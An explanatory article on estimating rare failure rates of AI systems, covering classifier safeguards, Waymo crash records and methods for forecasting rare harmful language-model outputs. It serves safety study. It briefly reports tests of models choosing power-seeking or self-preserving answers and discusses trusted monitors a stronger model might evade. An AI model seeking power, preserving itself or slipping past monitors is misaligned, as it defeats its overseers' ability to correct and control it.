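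A developer can get a more useful number by testing the actual safeguards on the same realistic attacks. Take the two classifiers from the customer-database example, which miss 10% and 8% of harmful commands. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 such commands, the first misses 100 and the second also misses 40 of those. The filter's failure probability is then about 0.042 instead of 0.01, and permanent data loss happens about once in 240 years instead of once in 1,000. The estimate that the second classifier misses 40% of what the first misses is precise enough to be useful, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

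This test works because the classifiers fail often. If the first missed only one command in 10,000, the developer would need about a million harmful commands to collect 100 misses. A language model could write them, but if it has the same blind spots as the classifiers, the test could leave out the attacks that defeat both. Many agents running one model are an even harder case, because they are more like copies of one program than separately built versions.

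### One fault that disables several systems

Nuclear analysts also have little data on digital control systems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who include Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, distinguish two easily confused kinds of common-cause failure. In an "internal" one, redundant software doing the same job fails together. In an "external" one, a single digital failure disables several components, possibly in different systems with different jobs.

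Internal failures resemble two pumps failing together, so an alpha factor could in principle describe them. For external failures, Ma, Zhang and colleagues want analysts to model the dependence explicitly by connecting the digital system to everything that relies on it. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether nuclear operating records could supply the necessary figures. The study was still unfinished in July 2026.

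The customer-database example can have both problems. If both classifiers miss the same command, that is an internal failure. The other problem arises if the filter's server also runs the human reviewer's screen and commands go through unreviewed during an outage. If the server is down with probability 0.002, outages alone would cause 20 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.002 permanent losses a year, twice the original total from all causes. Buying the two classifiers from different companies wouldn't change that figure.

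## Driverless cars: what miles driven can show

Driverless taxis are among the few AI systems with a safety record that outsiders can check. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver. American operators must report crashes to the federal government, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. The record now provides a lot of evidence about injuries but much less about deaths.

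### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test such a system. Their example has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, it would take 114,000 years with one copy and 11 years with 10,000. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

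They also looked at two shortcuts. First, engineers can run some tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, all the tests together take only 1.3 years. But a flight computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. Second, engineers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

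Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the analyst started with no opinion about the rate, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion. Claiming higher reliability requires strong evidence from outside the test.

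Driverless cars have a much easier target than airliners, because they are usually compared with human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3 million hours, about 300 times less demanding than the airliner requirement.

### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the distance is 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

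A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. The same study, as cited in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), also found that if some deaths do occur, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than human drivers'.

By June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Waymo also says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, reaching 5 billion would take another 23 years.

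### Injuries

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The counts below follow from its published percentages. The intervals use the Poisson distribution and treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
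| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The result in the last row is the most fragile. Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Five additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 86%.

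Waymo's staff have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted the crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types and found no type in which Waymo had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their main problem was that companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. So they read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or possibly yes for only 22% of the 736 crashes,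 which involved several companies and included cars with a safety driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), which is close to Waymo's own result. The judgements are subjective, but the authors counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the two estimates agree closely in Phoenix (1.33 each) and Los Angeles (about 1.7 each), but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is still 4.6. The remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while IIHS averages over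 the whole urban area.

Waymo's approach is better for comparing drivers on the same streets, although the answer depends on a model of where people crash. Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 47% lower than the IIHS figure for human drivers, instead of 90% lower. Waymo still does better in this comparison, even though it is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that a human driver might not have reported.

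Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Waymo collaborated on that study, so it isn't independent.

Some of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a careful person. These results apply only to Waymo. Its competitors publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the operators,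 but this can't show how often crashes happen.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

The longer record is more informative, but Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. With about three crashes in that row, between zero and three were fatal. At the human rate in the IIHS data, the expected number over 271 million miles is about 6.0. (Kalra and Paddock's rate gives 3.0, partly because it counts deaths, while IIHS counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash.) How much the record shows depends heavily on the exact number:

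| Fatal crashes | Chance of this few at the human rate | Upper 95% bound on Waymo's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.5 times human |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.8 times human |
| 2 | 6% | 1.1 times human |
| 3 | 15% | 1.3 times human |

If Waymo's cars had been in zero or one fatal crash, but not two or three, the miles would support the claim that they have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The human figure is probably also too high for the streets Waymo uses. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slower crashes kill fewer people.

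The fall in serious injuries is good indirect evidence about deaths, since many fatal crashes could easily have ended in a serious injury instead. But the inference fails if serious injuries and deaths have different causes. If driverless cars very occasionally drove at full speed into something their sensors missed, those crashes would add little to the number of injuries but could still cause most of the deaths.

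### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses none of what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, and few people could justify one. When there are almost no failures to learn from, the details someone invented to complete the prior can determine the result.

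Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The analyst states only a few beliefs that they can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with these beliefs.

In their example, the developer aims for a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, one hundredth of human drivers' rate. Before road testing, the analyst is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The analyst has to prove only that the car's death rate is no higher than human drivers' rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

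If the cars drive n miles without a death, the worst prior has just two points. It puts the 90% exactly at ε, because a better car would be even more likely to produce a clean record, and the other 10% just above p, because a much worse car would be less likely to produce one. By Bayes' theorem, the clean record then multiplies the odds in favour of the car by about exp((p − ε)n).

Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 19/9:

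n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

An analyst who starts with 10% confidence needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million, nearly the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

One death raises the distance needed from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, by Zhao and colleagues' formula. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate that the analyst thinks possible, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against that rate. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹¹ instead, the distance would be about 710 million miles, or roughly half as far. Before the death, the analyst's guess about the lowest rate had no effect on the distance.

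The method reflects how little the analyst knows, but it doesn't justify the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify, such as one that safely stops the car. Waymo's record gives some reason for doubt. If its cars were 100 times safer than people for serious crashes as well as deaths, we would expect about 0.6 serious crashes, and the chance of three or more would be only 2%.

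### New cities, snow and software updates

All these calculations assume that future miles will resemble past ones. Zhao and colleagues also worked out what happens when they may not. A car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above, and the company then releases new software or moves to another city. The extra miles needed depend on the analyst's confidence that the new death rate is no higher than the old one:

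| Confidence that the change did no harm | Extra miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed at the start because the worst case is now an old version that was almost perfect and a new one that is slightly too dangerous. The old miles can't rule that out. The original 90% confidence also applied only to the old version, and an 80% chance that the new version is at least as good is a weaker starting point.

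If a company starts with no opinion about whether its updates are harmless, and all n so far have been, the chance that the next one will be harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods. That is 91% after nine harmless updates and 99% after 98. They add that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accordingly calls for some road testing of every new version.

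Waymo drives enough miles to make this practical for injuries. At 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about three serious crashes in three and a half weeks, so if a new software version had none in that time, we could be 95% confident that its rate was below the human rate. The same test for deaths would take 69 weeks by Kalra and Paddock's figure, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

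Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has carried over to a new city, Atlanta. In their first 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, about the same reduction as elsewhere. They had no serious crashes, but only 1.2 would be expected at the human rate, so there would be a 30% chance of seeing none even if the cars were no safer than human drivers.

However, Atlanta and Waymo's other cities in the data get little snow. If 5% of the miles in a new city were driven in snow, and the cars crashed 20 times as often in those miles, their overall crash rate would nearly double. The 271 million miles provide no evidence for or against this. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

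### One fault in every car

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's taxis stopped in the road at the same time. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and that so many cars asked together that the answers came late.

If that is right, this was a common-cause failure, because the cars shared software and staff. The same unusual input made many of them hesitate, and the staff's workload depended on how many cars were in trouble. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would therefore have found no problem. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each ask for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute. Staff who can answer 50 a minute can keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive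 each minute and the queue grows by 150 a minute.

Crash statistics miss most failures of this kind. A stopped taxi that blocks an ambulance can do serious harm without hitting anything, so the incident doesn't appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

A dangerous fault can also be present in every car before anyone notices it. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Although only one car had dragged anyone, Cruise then recalled the software in its whole fleet because every car used it.

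Miles are therefore a poor measure of exposure to fleet-wide failures. A thousand cars on the road during the same blackout add many miles of evidence, but from only one blackout. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026. The Poisson intervals above treat crashes as independent, so they are too narrow if crashes cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to test results that may be correlated.

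At its present rate, Waymo would have about 2.3 serious crashes a year, compared with about 44 for human drivers over the same distance. If a bad update or a strange event also caused 50 in a single day once every ten years on average, Waymo's long-run average would rise to 7.3 a year, about three times as high but still well below the human figure. A five-year record would have a 61% chance of containing no such day. Fleet-wide failures would have to cause more than 400 serious crashes each decade to cancel Waymo's advantage.

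### Simulation and the search for rare crashes

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much faster than a road can. There are two ways to use one, and they answer different questions.

The first is to imitate ordinary traffic and count crashes per simulated mile. *TeraSim* (2025) reports such a test of Autoware Universe, a driving program. In about 6,000 runs, the program crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver. The simulator gave the program the exact position of every object, so the figure leaves out mistakes in recognising objects. A good simulator can easily expose a program this poor. Showing that a program has a death rate as low as one per billion miles is much harder, because a small error in how simulated drivers behave could affect the result more than the program's own faults.

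The second is to search for crashes by changing the timing, speeds and positions until the car hits something. This finds many more failures, but the tester can learn almost nothing about the risk on the road from the share of tests that end in a crash. To estimate that risk, the tester has to weight each situation by how often it arises on the road.

Here is a made-up example, in which a child runs into the road ten times in a million miles:

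| Warning time | Times per million miles | Crashes in simulation | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 2 seconds | 9.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 0.09 | 1% | 0.0009 |
| Under 1 second | 0.01 | 40% | 0.004 |

If the tester runs each case equally often, the car hits the child in about 14% of tests. Weighting each case by how often it occurs on the road shows that the car would hit the child in about 0.05% of such encounters, or once in 200 million miles. This reweighting is the basis of importance sampling, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. Researchers also apply it to language models.

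More simulation would make the 40% more precise, but the 0.01 has to come from real streets. At that rate the event happens once in 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than three examples in Waymo's whole record. If the true frequency were five times higher, the crash rate would be about four times higher. Testers also have to think of simulating the child, and a search that varies only the timing of pedestrians will never include a traffic light outage.

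## Language models: forecasting rare harmful outputs

Testers can send a language model the same query thousands of times, which is impossible with a traffic situation on a real street. The answers vary because a computer picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. Testers can also read the probabilities behind each pick. Three groups of researchers have used these advantages to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting.

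Two of them start from the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to a particular query shows a given behaviour. The failure rate in use is the average elicitation probability over the input distribution. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or that one query in a million always gets one. Ordinary users would see just as many harmful answers either way, but in the second case, anyone who found the bad query could get a harmful answer every time.

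### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to use a small test to predict the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries.

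The forecasting method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of records. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises.

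Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues first convert each one into a score that has no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If the highest scores behave as the Gumbel distribution implies, the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least ψ is a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share, and a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. Each tenfold increase in n adds a fixed amount to the score and so divides −ln p by a fixed factor.

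Suppose a test shows that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least one in 10,000. Between these two points −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The line gives the remaining rows:

| Riskiest share of queries | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
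| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Extending a straight line in ln p instead would multiply the probability by 100 at every step and reach 100% at 1 in 100,000.

If the fitted line holds, the average failure rate is about 1.3 in a million, and about 90% of the harmful answers come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries contains one such query on average, so the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

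The forecast also depends on only a few measurements. If the second measured value were 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the riskiest 1 in 100,000 would be 6%, and if it were 0.003%, the forecast would be 0.3%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries are in the test.

Even a perfect line wouldn't give an exact forecast, because the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries depends partly on which queries are drawn. In this example, the highest probability would fall between 0.7% and 9% in nine out of ten sets of that size.

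### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities without sampling answers. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both. In the main experiment, they based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

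They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

| What they forecast | Error of the tail fit | Error of the bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
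| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |

The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

If the 47-fold average error covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These were probably forecasts of very small probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was less than 2 percentage points. Confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion rarely matters to a developer, but the developer can't tell from the forecast whether to expect that kind of error or a more serious one.

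For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The tail fit underestimated 34% of the time and the bell curve 72%. In a related experiment on choosing between models to write test queries, the tail fit again tended to overestimate, more so over longer extrapolations.

A model can word the same harmful information in many ways, so a fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for it. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked each answer for a key term. They limited this experiment to topics where no query in a sample of 100 had an elicitation probability of 50% or more. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and they were correct 75% of the time about whether the highest probability in the larger set would exceed 50%.

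Jones and colleagues also tested whether 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as telling the model to act as a sales or medical assistant, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 15% on average, compared with about 30% for the bell curve. They acknowledge that the results are limited evidence of what a model would do with real power.

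None of these forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the method should extend to billions of queries with "only slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The forecasts will be too high if the scores have a ceiling, and too low if the tail is heavier than the Gumbel distribution allows. Jones and colleagues suggest testing which type of distribution fits each case and adding uncertainty ranges, which their forecasts lack.

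### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given query, not just one fixed sentence. They began by measuring how much a single answer can miss. They sent 313 harmful queries from a public benchmark to five models and had another model judge the answers. The table compares the single answer each model gives when it always picks the likeliest token with 10,000 random samples:

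| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's false alarms can't explain most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on that model's answers than on Olmo's. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a query with no harmful answers would still have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. Olmo's figure would then be at least 63%, but it is 17.9%, which implies that the judge wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers.

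### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute and still can't measure a probability much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the reweighting method from the example of the child running into the road. They sample answers from a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference between the two versions.

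Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to the query, and q(y) the probability that the less safe version gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(y)h(y) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) doesn't change the sum:

P = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

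The right-hand side is the average of h(y)p(y)/q(y) over answers from the less safe version. With k sampled answers, the estimate is therefore

P ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Testers can easily compute both probabilities for any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The estimate is right on average as long as the less safe version has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original can give. The testers' choice of less safe version affects how much the estimate varies between runs.

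Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the less safe version gives one 20% of the time. In the ideal case, every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 samples from the less safe version, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers for the same precision, and 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

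In practice, the weights vary a lot, so the measured reduction in sample size is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer. They report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000, but their benchmark is weak at that level because 10,000 ordinary samples contain about one harmful answer on average. The reduction could be larger for rarer answers, but they had no reliable figures to compare with.

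The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, one with probability 1 in 100,000 and the other with probability 9 in 100,000. The less safe version gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly contain none of the second kind, so the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, and most repeated runs will agree closely. In about one run in 200, an answer of the second kind will appear with a weight of 9 and push the estimate up to nearly 2%. The average over many runs is correct, but a single run will probably be wrong.

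### Harmless rewording and new queries

An estimate that takes less compute let Angell and colleagues test how much a query's wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had another language model reword each of 309 benchmark queries 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. Many rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. The worst rewording of one query to Llama-3.1-8B raised it from about one in 7 million to one in 700, and a rewording of one query to Phi-4 raised it from less than one in a million to 19%.

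Each of these is the most extreme of 25 estimates, so luck may have exaggerated them. But in ordinary sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. Testing only one wording of each dangerous question is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users ask in their own words.

Angell and colleagues deal with this by estimating the risk over many queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is no higher than τ, the chance that n new queries include at least one above τ is

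1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings gave accurate predictions for the other 70%.

This was an easy test because the predictions apparently didn't have to cover any new topics. Angell and colleagues appear to have divided the rewordings at random, which would put rewordings of nearly every original question in both groups. The formula also treats queries as independent, but real users copy one another. If someone posts online a query with a 1.7% elicitation probability and 10,000 people try it, about 170 of them will get a harmful answer.

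Combining the two methods would fix a weakness in each. Importance sampling could replace Jones and colleagues' fixed sentence, and the tail fit could extend Angell and colleagues' estimates to rarer queries. But Angell and colleagues' way of making the less safe version requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

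### Estimating failures without finding any

Both approaches need queries with a measurable chance of producing a bad answer. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a trillion, testers may never find a query to start from. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating such probabilities from the model's internal calculations.

One example in that post concerns a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large. If each is too large on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not produce an estimate this small. But this is the same problem as the AND gate, with 20 inputs instead of two. If one input in a billion makes all 20 quantities too large together, the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³¹. The centre's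 researchers present the example as an illustration, and much of their later work deals with finding dependencies of this kind.

Wu and Hilton (2024) carried out the centre's first experiments, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate the probability that a small language model would output a particular rare token. The models always output the most likely next token, so the only randomness came from the input, which they drew from a precisely defined distribution.

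One approach was importance sampling, this time over inputs: they searched for inputs that produce the token and corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. The other was activation extrapolation, which uses ordinary inputs that don't produce the token and extrapolates from the model's internal numbers. The slides for the work, *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, describe one version:

1. Run n ordinary inputs through the model and record the logits, which are the scores it gives to every possible next token.
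2. Choose a direction in the space of logits that matters for the rare token.
3. Split each record into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, and count the share of the n² combinations in which the rare token has the highest score.

Pairing each input's part along the direction with every input's remainder turns 1,000 inputs into a million combinations. Suppose the rare token wins only when both parts take unusual values, and each unusual value appears once in the 1,000 records, on different inputs. Ordinary sampling then finds no case in which the token wins, while recombining finds one in a million. That estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but too low if whatever causes one unusual value also tends to cause the other.

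Importance sampling gave the best results, though activation extrapolation still beat ordinary sampling, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's research. The ranking disappointed the centre, which had developed activation extrapolation mainly to avoid having to find bad inputs.

### The centre's work since 2025

*ARC progress update* (2025) reports that ARC had adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can. ARC conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. It calls this the "matching sampling principle".

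The main result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a simple network that repeatedly multiplies its numbers by a table of weights and applies a fixed function, such as changing negative results to zero. The MLPs in this study had random weights, and their inputs followed bell curves.

Sampling isn't always necessary. For example, each number in the first layer is a weighted sum of bell-curve inputs, so it also follows a bell curve, and the weights determine its standard deviation. The formula for the bell curve gives about a one in 3.5 million chance that the number exceeds five standard deviations, which would take millions of samples to estimate by counting.

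Later layers are harder because changing negative numbers to zero distorts the bell curves. Wu and colleagues' algorithm calculates the mean of each number in a layer and how the numbers vary together. For more precision, it also tracks cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. It uses each layer's statistics to calculate the next layer's, without running the network on any input.

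They prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best algorithm needs less computing time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers networks that apply polynomial functions, while most of the experiments used networks that set negative numbers to zero. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 numbers each, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the program for real hardware.

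The advantage was greater for rare events. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computation as sampling N inputs. Sampling N inputs would have had only a 1% chance of producing such an event.

But a random network does nothing useful, and training creates the kind of structure that this algorithm ignores. The centre's 2024 post gives an example in which one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but a method that models one layer at a time discards the link between the first answer and the input, so it estimates a 50% chance of a match. With 20 such checks, it would estimate about a one-in-a-million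 chance that all of them pass, when the true probability is 100%.

The centre hopes to solve this by updating the estimate throughout training, so that it includes the structure that training adds. The same progress update mentions advances on trained networks with two layers. The researchers say that even matching sampling on most of the larger models in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained models, would be a major breakthrough. One of those larger models has 432 parameters, while the smallest model that Angell and colleagues tested has about a billion. These results advance the mathematics, but they don't yet provide a failure rate for any model that people use.

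### Would a monitor do the same job?

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the centre needs a detector that recognises one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model inspect the stronger model's proposed actions. One objection is that the same detector could instead check every action and block the bad ones. It would then see the real inputs, so nobody would have to guess the input distribution.

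The centre replies that checking every action may require too many resources, and that blocking an action can be catastrophic when there is no safe alternative. For example, an AI system managing an emergency can't always stop and wait. The centre also argues that estimation could work with a much worse detector than monitoring needs. A detector that recognises one catastrophe in a million is nearly useless for monitoring, but if an estimator can handle very small probabilities, it could use that detector to distinguish a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe from one that never does.

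The last point is the best argument for the centre's programme, but it depends on an estimator that doesn't exist yet. Most chatbots can safely refuse to answer, so a monitor is the better choice for them today. Neither approach works if the stronger model can find catastrophic actions that the detector has no chance of recognising.

### Judges, hidden triggers and attackers

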